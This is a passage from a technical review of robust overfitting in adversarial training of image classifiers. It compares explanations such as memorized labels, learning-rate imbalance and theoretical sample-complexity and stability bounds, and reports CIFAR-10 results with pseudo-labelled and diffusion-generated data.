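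Results with co-teaching also count against the simple version of the small-loss account. Co-teaching discards large-loss images, which shouldn't help according to Yu and colleagues, but Dong, Xu and colleagues found that it cut the drop from 5.9 points to 1.1. The results might conflict because co-teaching uses a second network to choose the images, or because it starts selecting them much earlier than epoch 100.

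Part of the dispute is about when to measure difficulty. An attacked image can have a large loss for the first 100 epochs and a small loss soon after the learning rate falls, because the network has memorized it. Dong, Xu and colleagues would call this image hard, while Yu and colleagues would count it among the small-loss images that cause the decline. Yu and colleagues' finding about images that move into the small-loss range fits this reading well. A cleaner experiment would rank the images by difficulty using a separate network, remove the hardest ones from the start, and compare the result with removing the same number at random.

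Lin, Han and Yu (2023), in *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, extend the memorization account to ordinary training and to the collapse of single-step training. They found that when a network over-memorizes an attacked image, it also tends to make high-confidence predictions on the clean version. Their method therefore removes or augments images whose clean versions receive such predictions, and they report that it reduces all three kinds of overfitting. Because it targets images the network has already learned, the method is closer in practice to MLCAT than to discarding hard images. Lin's doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), includes the same work as a chapter, so it isn't an independent replication.

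### A weakening attack

Perhaps the network doesn't learn its training images too well but learns to evade the attack used in training. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Overfitting or Underfitting?*, call this perturbation underfitting. They measure how far an attack f falls short of the worst case:

$$G = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - L(\theta, x+f(\theta,x,y), y)$$

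Training minimizes the second loss. The network can lower it by becoming robust, which also lowers the first loss, or by changing so that f no longer finds the harmful perturbations. In the latter case G grows, and the usual objective does not prevent that.

In a single-step adversarial training run on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 44.36% at epoch 20 to zero at epoch 21. When perturbations from each epoch were tested on a separate network trained with PGD-10, their strength fell to about that of random noise at epoch 21. The gap G, measured with PGD-10 as a stand-in for the worst case, jumped at the same epoch. Training the attack's starting point and step size to increase the loss largely prevented the collapse.

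The full method, APART, also perturbs the input of each block of layers. A PreAct ResNet-18 trained with APART for 30 epochs had 49.30% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 47.43% for PGD-10 training. Each epoch took 29 seconds instead of 133. The evaluation used PGD and similar attacks, not AutoAttack, and the short training run gives robust overfitting little time to develop.

This is good evidence about catastrophic overfitting, but Li and colleagues apply the explanation to robust overfitting as well. They point out that G also grew throughout training with five-step PGD, and that robust accuracy fell less for PGD-10 than for the single-step attack. For PGD-10 it fell from 47.43% at epoch 30 to 31.71% at epoch 200, about twice the fall that Rice and colleagues measured. The comparison with the single-step attack depends on including the collapse from catastrophic overfitting. When Rice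 and colleagues avoided that collapse, robust error rose less in single-step training than in their main PGD run.

Stutz and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 trained with PGD resisted AutoAttack, a stronger attack, on almost 90% of training images but fewer than 40% of test images. The network had become robust to strong attacks, but mostly around the images it had trained on. If it had only learned to evade PGD, AutoAttack should have succeeded on the training images too.

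Dong, Liu and Shang, three of the four researchers who proposed the underfitting account, later attributed robust overfitting to label noise in their 2021 paper. For PGD training, the label noise explanation fits the evidence better.

### The minimax game

An attack can also become too weak relative to the trainer, even if it still finds the worst case. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) treats adversarial training as a game between a trainer that lowers the loss and an attacker that raises it. At a high learning rate, the trainer can't make the fine adjustments needed to memorize individual attacked images, and robust accuracy levels off. Reducing the learning rate lets the trainer fit small details of the decision boundary, while the attacker's budget stays the same.

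In their experiment, robust test accuracy didn't decline when they never reduced the learning rate. When they reduced it at different times, the decline followed the reduction each time. Dividing the rate by larger numbers at epoch 100, up to 20, produced steadily more overfitting.

One test for memorization used attacked training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60, and gave the same images to checkpoints from epoch 150 onwards. Checkpoints trained without a learning rate reduction still classified fewer than 25% of them correctly. Checkpoints trained with a reduction classified most of them correctly, but this improvement didn't carry over to attacked test images.

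Wang and colleagues propose an explanation for how such memorization lowers test robustness. It involves non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. Suppose an attack adds dog-like texture to a training image of a cat, and the network classifies it as a dog. After the learning rate reduction, the network memorizes the label "cat" for this image, and so partly learns to associate dog-like texture with cats. An attacker can then exploit this false association by adding more dog-like texture to a test photograph of a dog, which may lead the network to classify it as a cat. Such texture is easy to find when starting from a dog.

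This account predicts that if many attacked cats were mistaken for dogs before the reduction, more attacked dogs should be mistaken for cats after it. They measured this relationship across pairs of classes, and it grew steadily stronger after the reduction but stayed close to zero without one. The table of errors between classes also became more symmetrical, and attacked test images contained fewer features of the class the network wrongly chose. A general theory of overfitting wouldn't predict these patterns, so they are the best evidence for this account.

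*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tracks individual test images that were robust at the best checkpoint but not at the last. The network still classified these images correctly without an attack, but its predictions on them had become much more sensitive to perturbation. The paper attributes this to memorized noise that an attacker can use to override the robust features. The observation is compatible with false associations, though memorized labels could distort the decision boundary in much the same way.

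A sudden reduction in the learning rate can't be the only trigger of overfitting, since Rice and colleagues saw it on SVHN before any reduction, and Dong, Liu and Shang saw it at a fixed rate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that gentler schedules only delay the decline in robust accuracy. The decline probably depends on how long the network trains at a rate low enough for it to memorize attacked images. Keeping the rate high isn't a useful remedy either, because robust accuracy peaks in the first epochs after a reduction.

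They therefore tried to restore the balance in three ways:

- They added a penalty for differences between the current network's predictions and those of a weight-averaged copy.
- They reduced the learning rate by a smaller factor. Even with the ordinary loss, halving it instead of dividing it by ten gave the averaged network higher best robustness and only slight overfitting.
- They increased the training budget after the reduction. At 12/255, the averaged network had more than 57% accuracy under PGD-20 at the usual test budget of 8/255. A training budget of 16/255 was too large and lowered robustness.

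Their method ReBAT combines the penalty with the smaller reduction. Extending training from 200 to 500 epochs raised its final AutoAttack accuracy from 50.22% to 51.32% with CutMix and a PreAct ResNet-18. Weight averaging with CutMix gained only 0.1 points from the same extension. ReBAT++ also increases the training budget, and this change reduced clean accuracy on the PreAct ResNet-18 by about three points.

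### Location in the network

*On Intriguing Layer-Wise Properties of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Nguyen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that robust overfitting depends mostly on how training optimizes the network's later layers. It reports that regularizing only those layers, while training the earlier ones as usual, eliminated robust overfitting and improved robustness.

*The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization* (2024) supports this with a different intervention, resetting some of the weights during training. In a PreAct ResNet-18, resetting weights in the early blocks often lowered robust test accuracy, while resetting them in the last two of its four blocks reduced the robust generalization gap. The paper attributes this difference to early layers learning general features and later ones having more capacity to memorize.

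Capacity is a plausible reason, but it also makes the blocks hard to compare. The last block of a ResNet-18 contains about three-quarters of the network's weights, so treating it differently affects far more of the network than doing the same to the first block. These results trace most of the problem to the later layers of common residual networks, but they don't show that depth itself is the cause.

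Catastrophic overfitting is concentrated in different layers from robust overfitting. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that when single-step training collapsed, the early layers became distorted sooner and more severely than the later ones. This is another reason not to extend the perturbation underfitting explanation from single-step training to robust overfitting.

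### Which accounts can hold together

The accounts disagree much less if they describe parts of one process. In that process, a low learning rate lets the network memorize attacked images it previously got wrong, often difficult ones whose one-hot labels overstate how certain the class is. Once memorized, these images have a small loss. The memorization happens mostly in the later layers and creates false associations that make new images easier to attack. No single experiment has tested the whole sequence, but the main observations are consistent with it.

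Wang and colleagues object that label memorization can't explain why ordinary training hardly overfits. Dong, Xu and colleagues have a reasonable answer, which is that the labels are suitable for clean images and become unsuitable only under attack. Varying the perturbation budget is a sharper test. A larger budget makes one-hot labels less suitable, so the simplest version of the label account predicts that overfitting rises steadily with the budget. Wang and colleagues found that the decline in robust accuracy grew up to a budget of about 10/255 and then shrank, and they conclude that a very strong attack prevents memorization. The label account is also consistent with this, because an unsuitable label does harm only once the network fits it. At large budgets there is also less robust accuracy to lose, so a smaller fall doesn't necessarily mean less overfitting.

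The remedies don't settle the matter either. The table shows the AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, that Wang and colleagues reported. They chose the "best" checkpoints with PGD-20 on a validation set, so the final network sometimes scores higher under AutoAttack than the "best" one. Their MLCAT figures match those in the original paper, so they probably didn't rerun the method.

| Method | Suspected cause | ResNet-18, best | ResNet-18, final | WRN-34-10, best | WRN-34-10, final |
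|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | | 47.51 | 42.31 | 51.94 | 45.87 |
| Temporal ensembling | memorized labels | 50.12 | 49.09 | 52.88 | 50.56 |
| MLCAT, weight perturbation | small-loss images | 50.70 | 50.32 | 54.65 | 54.56 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | sharp minima | 50.09 | 49.85 | 53.32 | 53.38 |
| ReBAT | imbalance in the game | 51.13 | 51.22 | 54.78 | 54.80 |

On the smaller network, a ResNet-18, methods built on four different explanations reach final robust accuracies within about two points of one another. The methods also work in similar ways. Temporal ensembling keeps the network's predictions close to their running average, and ReBAT keeps them close to the predictions of a network with averaged weights. MLCAT perturbs the weights much as ordinary adversarial weight perturbation does, and gains only about half a point over it on this network. On the larger network,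 robust accuracy still dropped 2.3 points with temporal ensembling but hardly at all with the others, so softer targets alone may not prevent the drop in a network with more capacity.

ReBAT shows no measurable drop in robustness late in training on either network, but it still misclassifies about 49% of attacked test images with the ResNet-18 and 45% with the WRN-34-10. An explanation of the late drop therefore doesn't account for the low peak in robustness.

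## How much data robust learning needs in theory

*Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that a robust generalization gap of about 20 points remained after the improved methods of 2020 and 2021, with robust accuracy near 80% on training images and 60% on test images. Such a gap might remain however well training is tuned, because robust classification may need more examples than clean classification. Theorists have tried to prove this, but have explained the gap more often than the decline.

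### A Gaussian example

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) began with a Wide ResNet that fitted its adversarially perturbed CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly but had only 47% robust test accuracy. They asked whether any training method could do well with so few examples, and answered it for an artificial problem.

An input x in this problem is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input is x = yθ + g, where θ is a fixed but unknown vector and g is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every entry. The vector θ has length √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size, while σ can be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4). With that much noise and a large d, a single entry gives almost no information about the label, but all the entries together identify it.

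One example is enough to classify clean inputs. The learner sets its weights to w = yx, which equals θ plus noise, and classifies a new input by the sign of its inner product with w. For a new input with label y′ and noise g′, the score in favour of the correct class is

$$\langle w,\, y'x'\rangle = \langle \theta + g,\; \theta + g'\rangle = d + \langle\theta, g'\rangle + \langle g,\theta\rangle + \langle g, g'\rangle$$

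Multiplying Gaussian noise by ±1 doesn't change its distribution, so the labels drop out. The noise in the last term has a standard deviation of σ²√d. If σ = c·d^(1/4), this equals c²d, which is small compared with d when c is small. For example, if d = 10,000, σ = 5 and every entry of θ is 1 or −1, the score averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier gets fewer than one in 10,000 clean inputs wrong.

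An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Most of each weight is noise from the one training example, so the absolute weights average about 4 and sum to about 40,700. With ε = 0.25, the attack lowers the score by about 10,200, and the classifier gets roughly half of all new inputs wrong. The score on the training example is about 260,000, so the same attack doesn't change that prediction. The classifier therefore has a large robust generalization gap even though it never went through a long training run.

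More examples help by averaging out the noise in the weights. With n examples the noise falls to σ/√n, and while it still dominates, the sum of absolute weights is about 0.8dσ/√n. The average score under attack is positive only if

$$n > 0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$$

The number of examples needed for robust learning grows in proportion to √d, because σ² does. With σ = ½d^(1/4) and ε = 0.25, the threshold is about one example at d = 10,000 and about 100 at d = 100 million, while clean classification needs only one in both cases.

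This calculation covers one simple learner, but Schmidt and colleagues proved a lower bound for every possible learner. After n examples, the best estimate of θ is their average multiplied by n/(n + σ²), which shrinks it towards zero. Call this estimate m. As far as the learner can tell, new inputs of class +1 are centred on m and those of class −1 on −m. The attacker subtracts m from the first kind and adds it to the second. Both are then centred on zero with the same spread, and no rule can do better than guessing. The attack stays within the budget if no entry of m exceeds ε, which is the case when n is small. In exact form, the expected robust error of any learner is at least ½(1 − 1/d) if

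$$n \le \frac{\varepsilon^2\sigma^2}{8\ln d}$$

They also proved that averaging the examples is enough to learn robustly. If σ is at most d^(1/4)/32, then with high probability 64ε²√d examples give a robust error of at most 1%, for budgets up to ¼. At a budget of ¼, the bound is 112 examples for inputs the size of an MNIST digit (784 values), 222 for a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 values) and 1,552 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. At CIFAR-10 size, a single example is enough even under attack if the budget is below about 0.034.

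The useful result is that both bounds grow with √d, up to a logarithmic factor. Their specific values don't estimate what a real task requires. At the low noise level of the guarantee, one example would be enough for a CIFAR-sized input at a budget of ¼, so the upper bound of 222 is far too high. The lower bound is just as loose in the other direction. Even at the highest noise for which Schmidt and colleagues guarantee 99% clean accuracy from one example, it stays below one example at that budget until inputs have more than 100 billion values.

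Because the lower bound holds for any algorithm, no choice of weight decay, dropout or averaging could get around it, but prior knowledge of θ could. Schmidt and colleagues mention convolutional layers as a form of such knowledge, and a good augmentation may be another, since cropping teaches the network that a small shift doesn't change the class. Real images don't form two round Gaussian clouds as the model assumes. Their neighbouring pixels are highly correlated, and the noise relevant to classification may be much smaller than in the model. The model explains a gap between training and test robustness, but it doesn't include training time, so it can't explain why test robustness declines during training.

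### When a non-linear model removes the extra need

Schmidt and colleagues' second example is as easy to learn as the first when accuracy is measured on clean inputs, but robust learning needs a different amount of data. Each input value is either +1 or −1 and matches the pattern of the input's class with probability ½ + τ. For inputs the size of an MNIST digit, one training input is enough for 99% clean accuracy with high probability if τ is at least 0.23, meaning that each value matches its class's pattern at least 73% of the time.

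The number of examples a linear classifier needs to become robust again grows roughly with √d. At budgets above 3τ, it misclassifies at least one input in six, however much data it has. But a classifier can first round every value to +1 or −1, which undoes any attack with a budget below 1. If an attacker lowers a value from +1 to +0.3, rounding restores it to +1. With rounding, one example is enough for robustness too.

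The prediction held for MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced a network's first layer with fixed thresholding filters, it needed far fewer training examples to reach a given robust accuracy. The same filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where intermediate colour values carry information. The need for extra data therefore depends on the kind of data and on whether the network's architecture suits it. On all three datasets they tried (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN), reaching a given accuracy under attack took more training examples than reaching the same accuracy without an attack.

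The extra examples may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part, which measures whether predictions change under attack. Only the accuracy part depends on labels. They conclude that with enough unlabelled data, robust generalization can be almost as easy as ordinary generalization.

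However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that more training data can either help or hurt the accuracy of robust models on clean test data. It also cites a proof that the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models can widen as data is added. This gap is different from the one between robust training and test accuracy.

### Rademacher complexity and input dimension

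Schmidt and colleagues fixed the data distribution and allowed any learner. Rademacher complexity, the measure of how well a class of models can fit random labels, instead fixes the class and works for any distribution. If sᵢ is a random label of +1 or −1 for the i-th of n training inputs, and h ranges over the models in the class, then

$$\text{complexity} = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sup_{h}\,\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,h(x_i)\Big]$$

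If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a class that can match any labelling has a complexity of 1, and a single fixed model has a complexity of 0.

The complexity bound that Vilucchio and colleagues used to compare weight penalties can grow with the input dimension. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, showed that this dependence is real and not a weakness of the proof. For linear classifiers whose weights have an ℓp norm of at most W, under an ℓ∞ attack,

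$$\max\Big(R,\; c\,\varepsilon W\frac{d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}\Big) \;\le\; R_{\text{adv}} \;\le\; R + \varepsilon W\frac{d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

where R is the complexity without an attack, R_adv the complexity with one, and c a constant between 0 and 1. The factor d^(1/q) is √d under an ℓ2 limit and 1 under an ℓ1 limit. For ReLU networks in which the product of the layers' spectral norms is at most r, they proved a lower bound:

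$$R_{\text{adv}} \;\ge\; c\,r\Big(\frac{\|X\|_F}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac dn}\Big)$$

Here ‖X‖_F is the square root of the sum of all the squared input values in the training set.

The second term grows with √d, but for images the first does too. If a typical colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, is v, then ‖X‖_F/n is about v√(d/n), and the whole bound is proportional to (v + ε)√(d/n). With v = 0.5 and ε = 8/255, the attack raises the bound by only 6%. The true complexity could rise by more, but this lower bound gives little reason to expect a gap as large as the one Yin and colleagues quote for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy was 96% in training and 47% in testing.

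Their experiment on dimension has a related limitation. They trained linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST digits at three image sizes and found a larger robust gap at higher dimensions. To keep the length of each image vector constant, they enlarged images by replacing every pixel of value a with four pixels of value a/2. This halved the contrast but left the attack budget unchanged, which for a linear classifier is equivalent to doubling the budget. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of dimension from that of a stronger attack.

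They also found that a stronger ℓ1 penalty reduced the gap for linear classifiers and for a four-layer network on MNIST. But a smaller gap doesn't by itself mean higher test robustness.

These bounds cover the worst model in the class, but training selects one network and in practice doesn't impose the norm limits that the theorems assume. The bounds concern the size of the gap at given weight norms and don't predict a decline. Upper bounds for deep networks are even harder to prove. Yin and colleagues prove one for networks with a single hidden layer by replacing the worst-case loss with a computable overestimate. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* argues that bounds on such a replacement can't bound the robust generalization gap.

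### Stability and training time

Algorithmic stability takes the training process into account. Suppose we train a network twice with the same random choices, on two datasets that differ in one example. If the expected loss on any input differs by at most s between the two networks, the expected gap between test and training loss is also at most s. This is because a network that hardly depends on any single example can't have memorized much about it.

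Hardt and colleagues showed earlier that s is small for ordinary training when the loss is convex and smooth. In that case, taking a small gradient step on the same example doesn't move the two networks' weights further apart. The weights separate only when the differing example comes up, about once every n steps, and then by at most 2αL, where α is the learning rate and L is the largest possible gradient. After T steps, the expected gap in loss is at most 2αL²T/n, which is small when there are many examples.

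*Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) showed how this argument fails under attack. Suppose a model has one weight θ, and its loss is θδ, where the attacker chooses δ between −ε and ε. For a fixed δ, the loss is a straight line in θ, which is smooth. But the attacker flips the sign of δ when θ changes sign, so the worst-case loss is ε|θ|, which has a corner at zero. Take two copies of the model with weights of 0.01 and −0.01, and choose the step size α so that αε is 0.1. After one step on the same example, the weights are −0.09 and 0.09, so the distance between them has grown from 0.02 to 0.18.

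The same thing can happen at every step in a larger model. Let K be the most by which the weight gradient can change per unit of perturbation, as in the inequality that Dong, Xu and colleagues used to explain unstable training on random labels. Each step can then separate the weights by up to 2αKε more, and for a convex loss the expected gap satisfies

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; L\Big(2K\varepsilon + \frac{2L}{n}\Big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t$$

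The new term grows with the perturbation budget ε and with training time, and it disappears when ε is zero. Earlier bounds for non-smooth losses also had an extra term, but it didn't depend on ε, so they couldn't explain why ordinary training generalizes better than adversarial training. Xiao and colleagues also show that a weak attack in training makes the bound worse.

This gives a theoretical reason for early stopping. Longer training reduces the training loss but loosens the bound on the gap. With a constant learning rate, write S = αT for the total amount of training and D for the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. The excess test loss is then at most

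$$\Big(\frac{2L^2}{n} + 2LK\varepsilon\Big)S + \frac{D^2}{S} + L^2\alpha$$

which is smallest at S = D/√(2L²/n + 2LKε). With invented values of L = K = D = 1, 50,000 examples and a budget of 8/255, the best S is about 4. Without the attack it is about 158, so adversarial training should stop about 40 times sooner.

Of the theories in this section, stability comes closest to explaining both the gap and the decline. But a rising upper bound doesn't prove that test robustness falls, and the details match practice poorly. With the same invented constants and a learning rate of 0.1, the bound allows a loss gap of 2.5 after one epoch on CIFAR-10, more than the loss from random guessing among ten classes.

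The bound also doesn't match the timing of robust overfitting. It depends on the sum of the learning rates, so it grows ten times more slowly after the rate falls tenfold, which is when robust overfitting usually begins. In the 110-epoch training log of Rice and colleagues, the 50 epochs after the reduction add only 8% to that sum, but the measured gap went from about −1 to 16 points.

Xiao and colleagues also report that, in theory, cyclic learning rates and weight averaging make training more stable. The effect of averaging depends on how far back the average reaches. If the distance between two runs grows steadily, averaging all the weights since the start halves that distance. The usual running average lags by only about 1,000 of the 78,200 steps in a 200-epoch run, so it reduces the distance by only about 1%. This added stability therefore explains little of what averaging achieves in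 practice.

The new term in the stability bound also doesn't shrink as the training set grows. Schmidt and colleagues proved that enough data makes averaging robust in their model, and the complexity bound for linear classifiers goes to zero as n increases. The stability bound must therefore greatly overstate the gap for large training sets, so it shouldn't count as evidence that more data can't help.

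Deep networks also violate its assumptions. Their loss isn't convex in the weights, ReLU isn't smooth, and standard training adds momentum and batch normalization. Later work relaxes some of this:

- *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) averages the effect of changing an example over the data instead of taking the worst case, so its bounds reflect the data distribution. They grow with the budget and cover ordinary training when the budget is zero.
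- Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, extend the convex result to several learners that exchange weights over a network. They tested it with logistic regression on artificial data, ten learners having ten examples each, and the robust gap grew with both the budget and the number of steps. This supports the theory in a case where its assumptions hold.
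- Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, derive a version for cross-entropy loss. It requires a learning rate that falls in proportion to 1/t, which is much faster than in practice. Part of its extra term also remains at a budget of zero, so the attack isn't the only source. Across their 229 trained models, adversarial training generally had a larger generalization error than methods that train on random perturbations.

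If the corners in the loss are the problem, smoothing them should help. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) does this with a Moreau envelope, which replaces the loss h(θ) with the minimum over u of h(u) + ‖u − θ‖²/(2μ). For ε|θ|, this turns the corner at zero into a parabola. This smoothing removes the extra term from the bound, and the paper reports that it reduces robust overfitting in practice. The result is encouraging for the theory, but methods that smooth the loss for other reasons, such as adversarial weight perturbation, also reduce robust overfitting.

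### Expressive power

Li, Jin and colleagues argue in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) that more data doesn't help if the network can't represent a robust classifier. They consider two classes separated widely enough that a robust classifier exists. A ReLU network with roughly nd parameters, where d is the input dimension, can then be robust on all n training examples by memorizing a small region around each one. But for some data distributions, low robust test error requires a network whose size grows exponentially with d, even when a linear boundary separates the clean classes.

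This is because a high-dimensional space has room for a vast number of well-separated points. A cube with 3,072 dimensions has 2^3072 corners, or about 10^925, and a network of ordinary size can't produce every possible labelling of them. If the data lies on a surface with only k dimensions, the required network size is exponential in k rather than in the full dimension.

This is a worst-case result. Real images have far more structure than arbitrary labels on the corners of a cube, and people classify them robustly, so an exponentially large network is probably unnecessary for them. The theorem still shows that fitting attacked training images can be much easier than robust classification in general. That is a reason to expect a gap, but it does not explain the decline.

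It also leaves open why clean accuracy is good in the same networks. *Why Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting Both Happen in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023) shows that a moderately sized network that classifies clean inputs well can memorize the region around every training example with about nd extra parameters. The resulting network has high clean accuracy and almost perfect robust training accuracy but poor robust test accuracy, as in practice.

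They then prove that a two-layer convolutional network trained on structured artificial data passes through three phases and ends in this memorizing state. The proof explains how a gap opens during training. Robust test accuracy would fall from an earlier peak only if memorization also damaged something the network had already learned, as in the false associations that Wang and colleagues describe. Practical networks are much deeper and train on less orderly data.

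### The law of robustness

The product nd also appears in the law of robustness, which Bubeck and Sellke proved for a broad class of data distributions. Under this law, a network that fits noisy training data more closely than the noise should allow needs at least about nd parameters to be smooth, meaning that small changes to the input cause only small changes in the output. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million, while a ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights.

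The law describes how a network behaves around its training data, and Bubeck and Sellke left its relation to robust test error as an open problem. *Does Order Matter*, from 2026, connects the two for squared loss. Let ν be the part of the labels' variance that no classifier can predict, r the clean training loss, ρ an ℓ2 budget, and Λ the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. Then

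$$\text{robust gap} \;\ge\; \nu - \big(\sqrt{r} + \Lambda\rho\big)^2$$

The robust test loss can't be lower than ν. A smooth network that fits its training labels closely also fits them under attack, so its robust training loss is low. The robust generalization gap is at least ν minus that training loss. With invented values of ν = 0.09, r = 0.01 and Λρ = 0.1, the robust training loss is at most 0.04, so the gap is at least 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05.

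This result proves that a gap exists, but it doesn't show that the attack causes it. In the same example, the guaranteed gap is 0.08 with no attack and falls to zero when Λρ reaches 0.2, whereas measured gaps are larger under attack than without one.

The paper then examines whether robust loss changes how smooth a network can be. Over all networks in the class, the Lipschitz constant grows at least as fast as n^(1/d), the same rate as in earlier work. For 50,000 images (n) with 3,072 values each (d), n^(1/d) is 1.0035, and doubling the number of images raises it to 1.0038, so the bound hardly constrains image classifiers. When the analysis includes only networks with low loss, the bound depends on the budget as well as the number of examples.

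Neither version involves training time, so neither predicts a decline over the course of training. Both also require noisy labels, and ν includes only noise in the labels of clean images. It excludes labels that become unsuitable only under attack, which Dong, Xu and colleagues blame for robust overfitting.

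## Unlabelled and generated training data

In theory, robust classification can need far more examples than ordinary classification, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 labelled training images. Researchers have added unlabelled photographs, which a classifier labels, and images generated by a model trained on the original ones. Adding either kind can raise the best robust accuracy by more than six percentage points, and with enough images, robust accuracy no longer declines late in training.

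### Pseudo-labelling

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, added 500,000 pseudo-labelled images to CIFAR-10. They did this in four steps:

1. They started from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web that includes CIFAR-10 itself. They removed near-copies of the CIFAR-10 test images, which left about 66 million.
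2. They trained a classifier with eleven outputs, one for each CIFAR-10 class and one for "none of these". For each class, they kept the 50,000 images it was most confident about.
3. They trained a second classifier in the ordinary way on the labelled CIFAR-10 images and used its predictions as labels for the new ones. Its accuracy on clean test images was 96.0%, higher than an adversarially trained network would have managed, so its labels were better.
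4. They trained a new WRN-28-10 with TRADES. Each batch had 128 original images and 128 pseudo-labelled ones.

Over 39,000 updates, the network saw each original image about 100 times and each pseudo-labelled image about ten times.

The resulting network had 62.5% robust accuracy under a PGD attack tuned against it, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES model. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 89.7% compared with 84.9%. The published model had a slightly larger architecture, so Carmon and colleagues also trained a WRN-28-10 with TRADES on the original images alone. With early stopping, it reached 54.1% robust accuracy, 8.4 points below the pseudo-labelled network. Accuracies are lower under AutoAttack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of published models evaluated with AutoAttack, lists the pseudo-labelled network at 59.53%, and Wu and colleagues measured 53.08% for TRADES without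 extra images.

The extra images also removed the decline in robust accuracy towards the end of training, under both sets of hyperparameters that Carmon and colleagues tried. They plotted robust accuracy during training using only 500 test images, which gives a sampling error of about two points, so they could have missed a small decline. Rice and colleagues' run with pseudo-labelled images fluctuated too much to show whether the extra images prevent the decline.

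### Images or labels

In an experiment on SVHN, almost all of the gain in robust accuracy from extra data came from the images rather than their true labels. SVHN has 73,000 core training images and 531,000 easier extra ones, all labelled. At a budget of 4/255, training on the core images alone gave 75.3% robust accuracy. Adding the extra images with pseudo-labels raised this to 86.0%, and adding them with their true labels raised it to 86.4%.

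The Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues suggests why wrong labels do so little harm. Its simple learner multiplies each input by its label and averages the results, which gives the vector θ plus noise. Inputs with wrong labels contribute −θ instead of θ, so if a share e of the labels is wrong, the average becomes (1 − 2e)θ plus noise. With a third of the labels wrong, the signal shrinks to a third but keeps its direction. Since noise falls with the square root of the number of inputs, the learner needs about nine times as many inputs to compensate. If half the inputs belong to neither class, the signal halves and the learner needs four times as many inputs in total.

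The labels do matter to some extent. TRADES has a stability term that needs no labels, so Carmon and colleagues also applied only that term to the extra images. Robust accuracy reached 56.5%, six percentage points lower than with pseudo-labels. The network apparently needs to learn which predictions to make on the new images as well as how to keep them stable.

A rough labeller is good enough, however. With a labelling classifier trained on only 8,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the final network was about as robust as one trained on all 50,000 labels without extra images. The classifier that selected the extra images still used all 50,000 labels. The selection could also be imperfect. Many of the images selected as frogs or deer showed neither animal, and results were about as good when only 80% of the images came from the selected set and the rest were random. With random images alone, the gain was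 negligible.

The same 500,000 images raised the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network by just 0.4 points. Theory predicts this pattern if 50,000 images are nearly enough for clean classification but far too few for robust classification.

### Replacing collected images with generated ones

CIFAR-10 is a subset of a much larger collection, but few other datasets are, so researchers looked for another source of extra images. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. It produces a new image by starting from pure noise and removing some of it at each step.

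In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) used generated images to reach 66.10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about nine points above the previous best result without extra collected images. They also found that unrealistic images sampled from a Gaussian distribution could improve robustness.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, replaced the generator with the newer elucidating diffusion model (EDM) and kept almost the same training procedure. Their EDM learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set and took about 20 steps to generate each image. It generates images of a requested class, and that class serves as the label. For the set of one million images, they generated five million and kept the 20% of each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. For larger sets, they kept every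 generated image.

They trained with TRADES, weight averaging and the usual weight decay of 5·10⁻⁴. Each epoch still contained 50,000 images, so adding generated images didn't make an epoch slower. With one million generated images, 30% of each batch came from CIFAR-10 and 70% from the generator. With more than a million, the split was 20% and 80%.

The table shows AutoAttack accuracy in per cent for a WRN-28-10 trained for 400 epochs. "Best" is the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on validation images, so the final network occasionally scores higher.

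| Generated images | Best | Final | Drop | Final clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37 | 45.29 | 9.08 | 82.59 |
| 50,000 | 55.71 | 48.85 | 6.86 | 85.47 |
| 100,000 | 58.85 | 53.42 | 5.43 | 87.47 |
| 200,000 | 59.91 | 59.11 | 0.80 | 89.48 |
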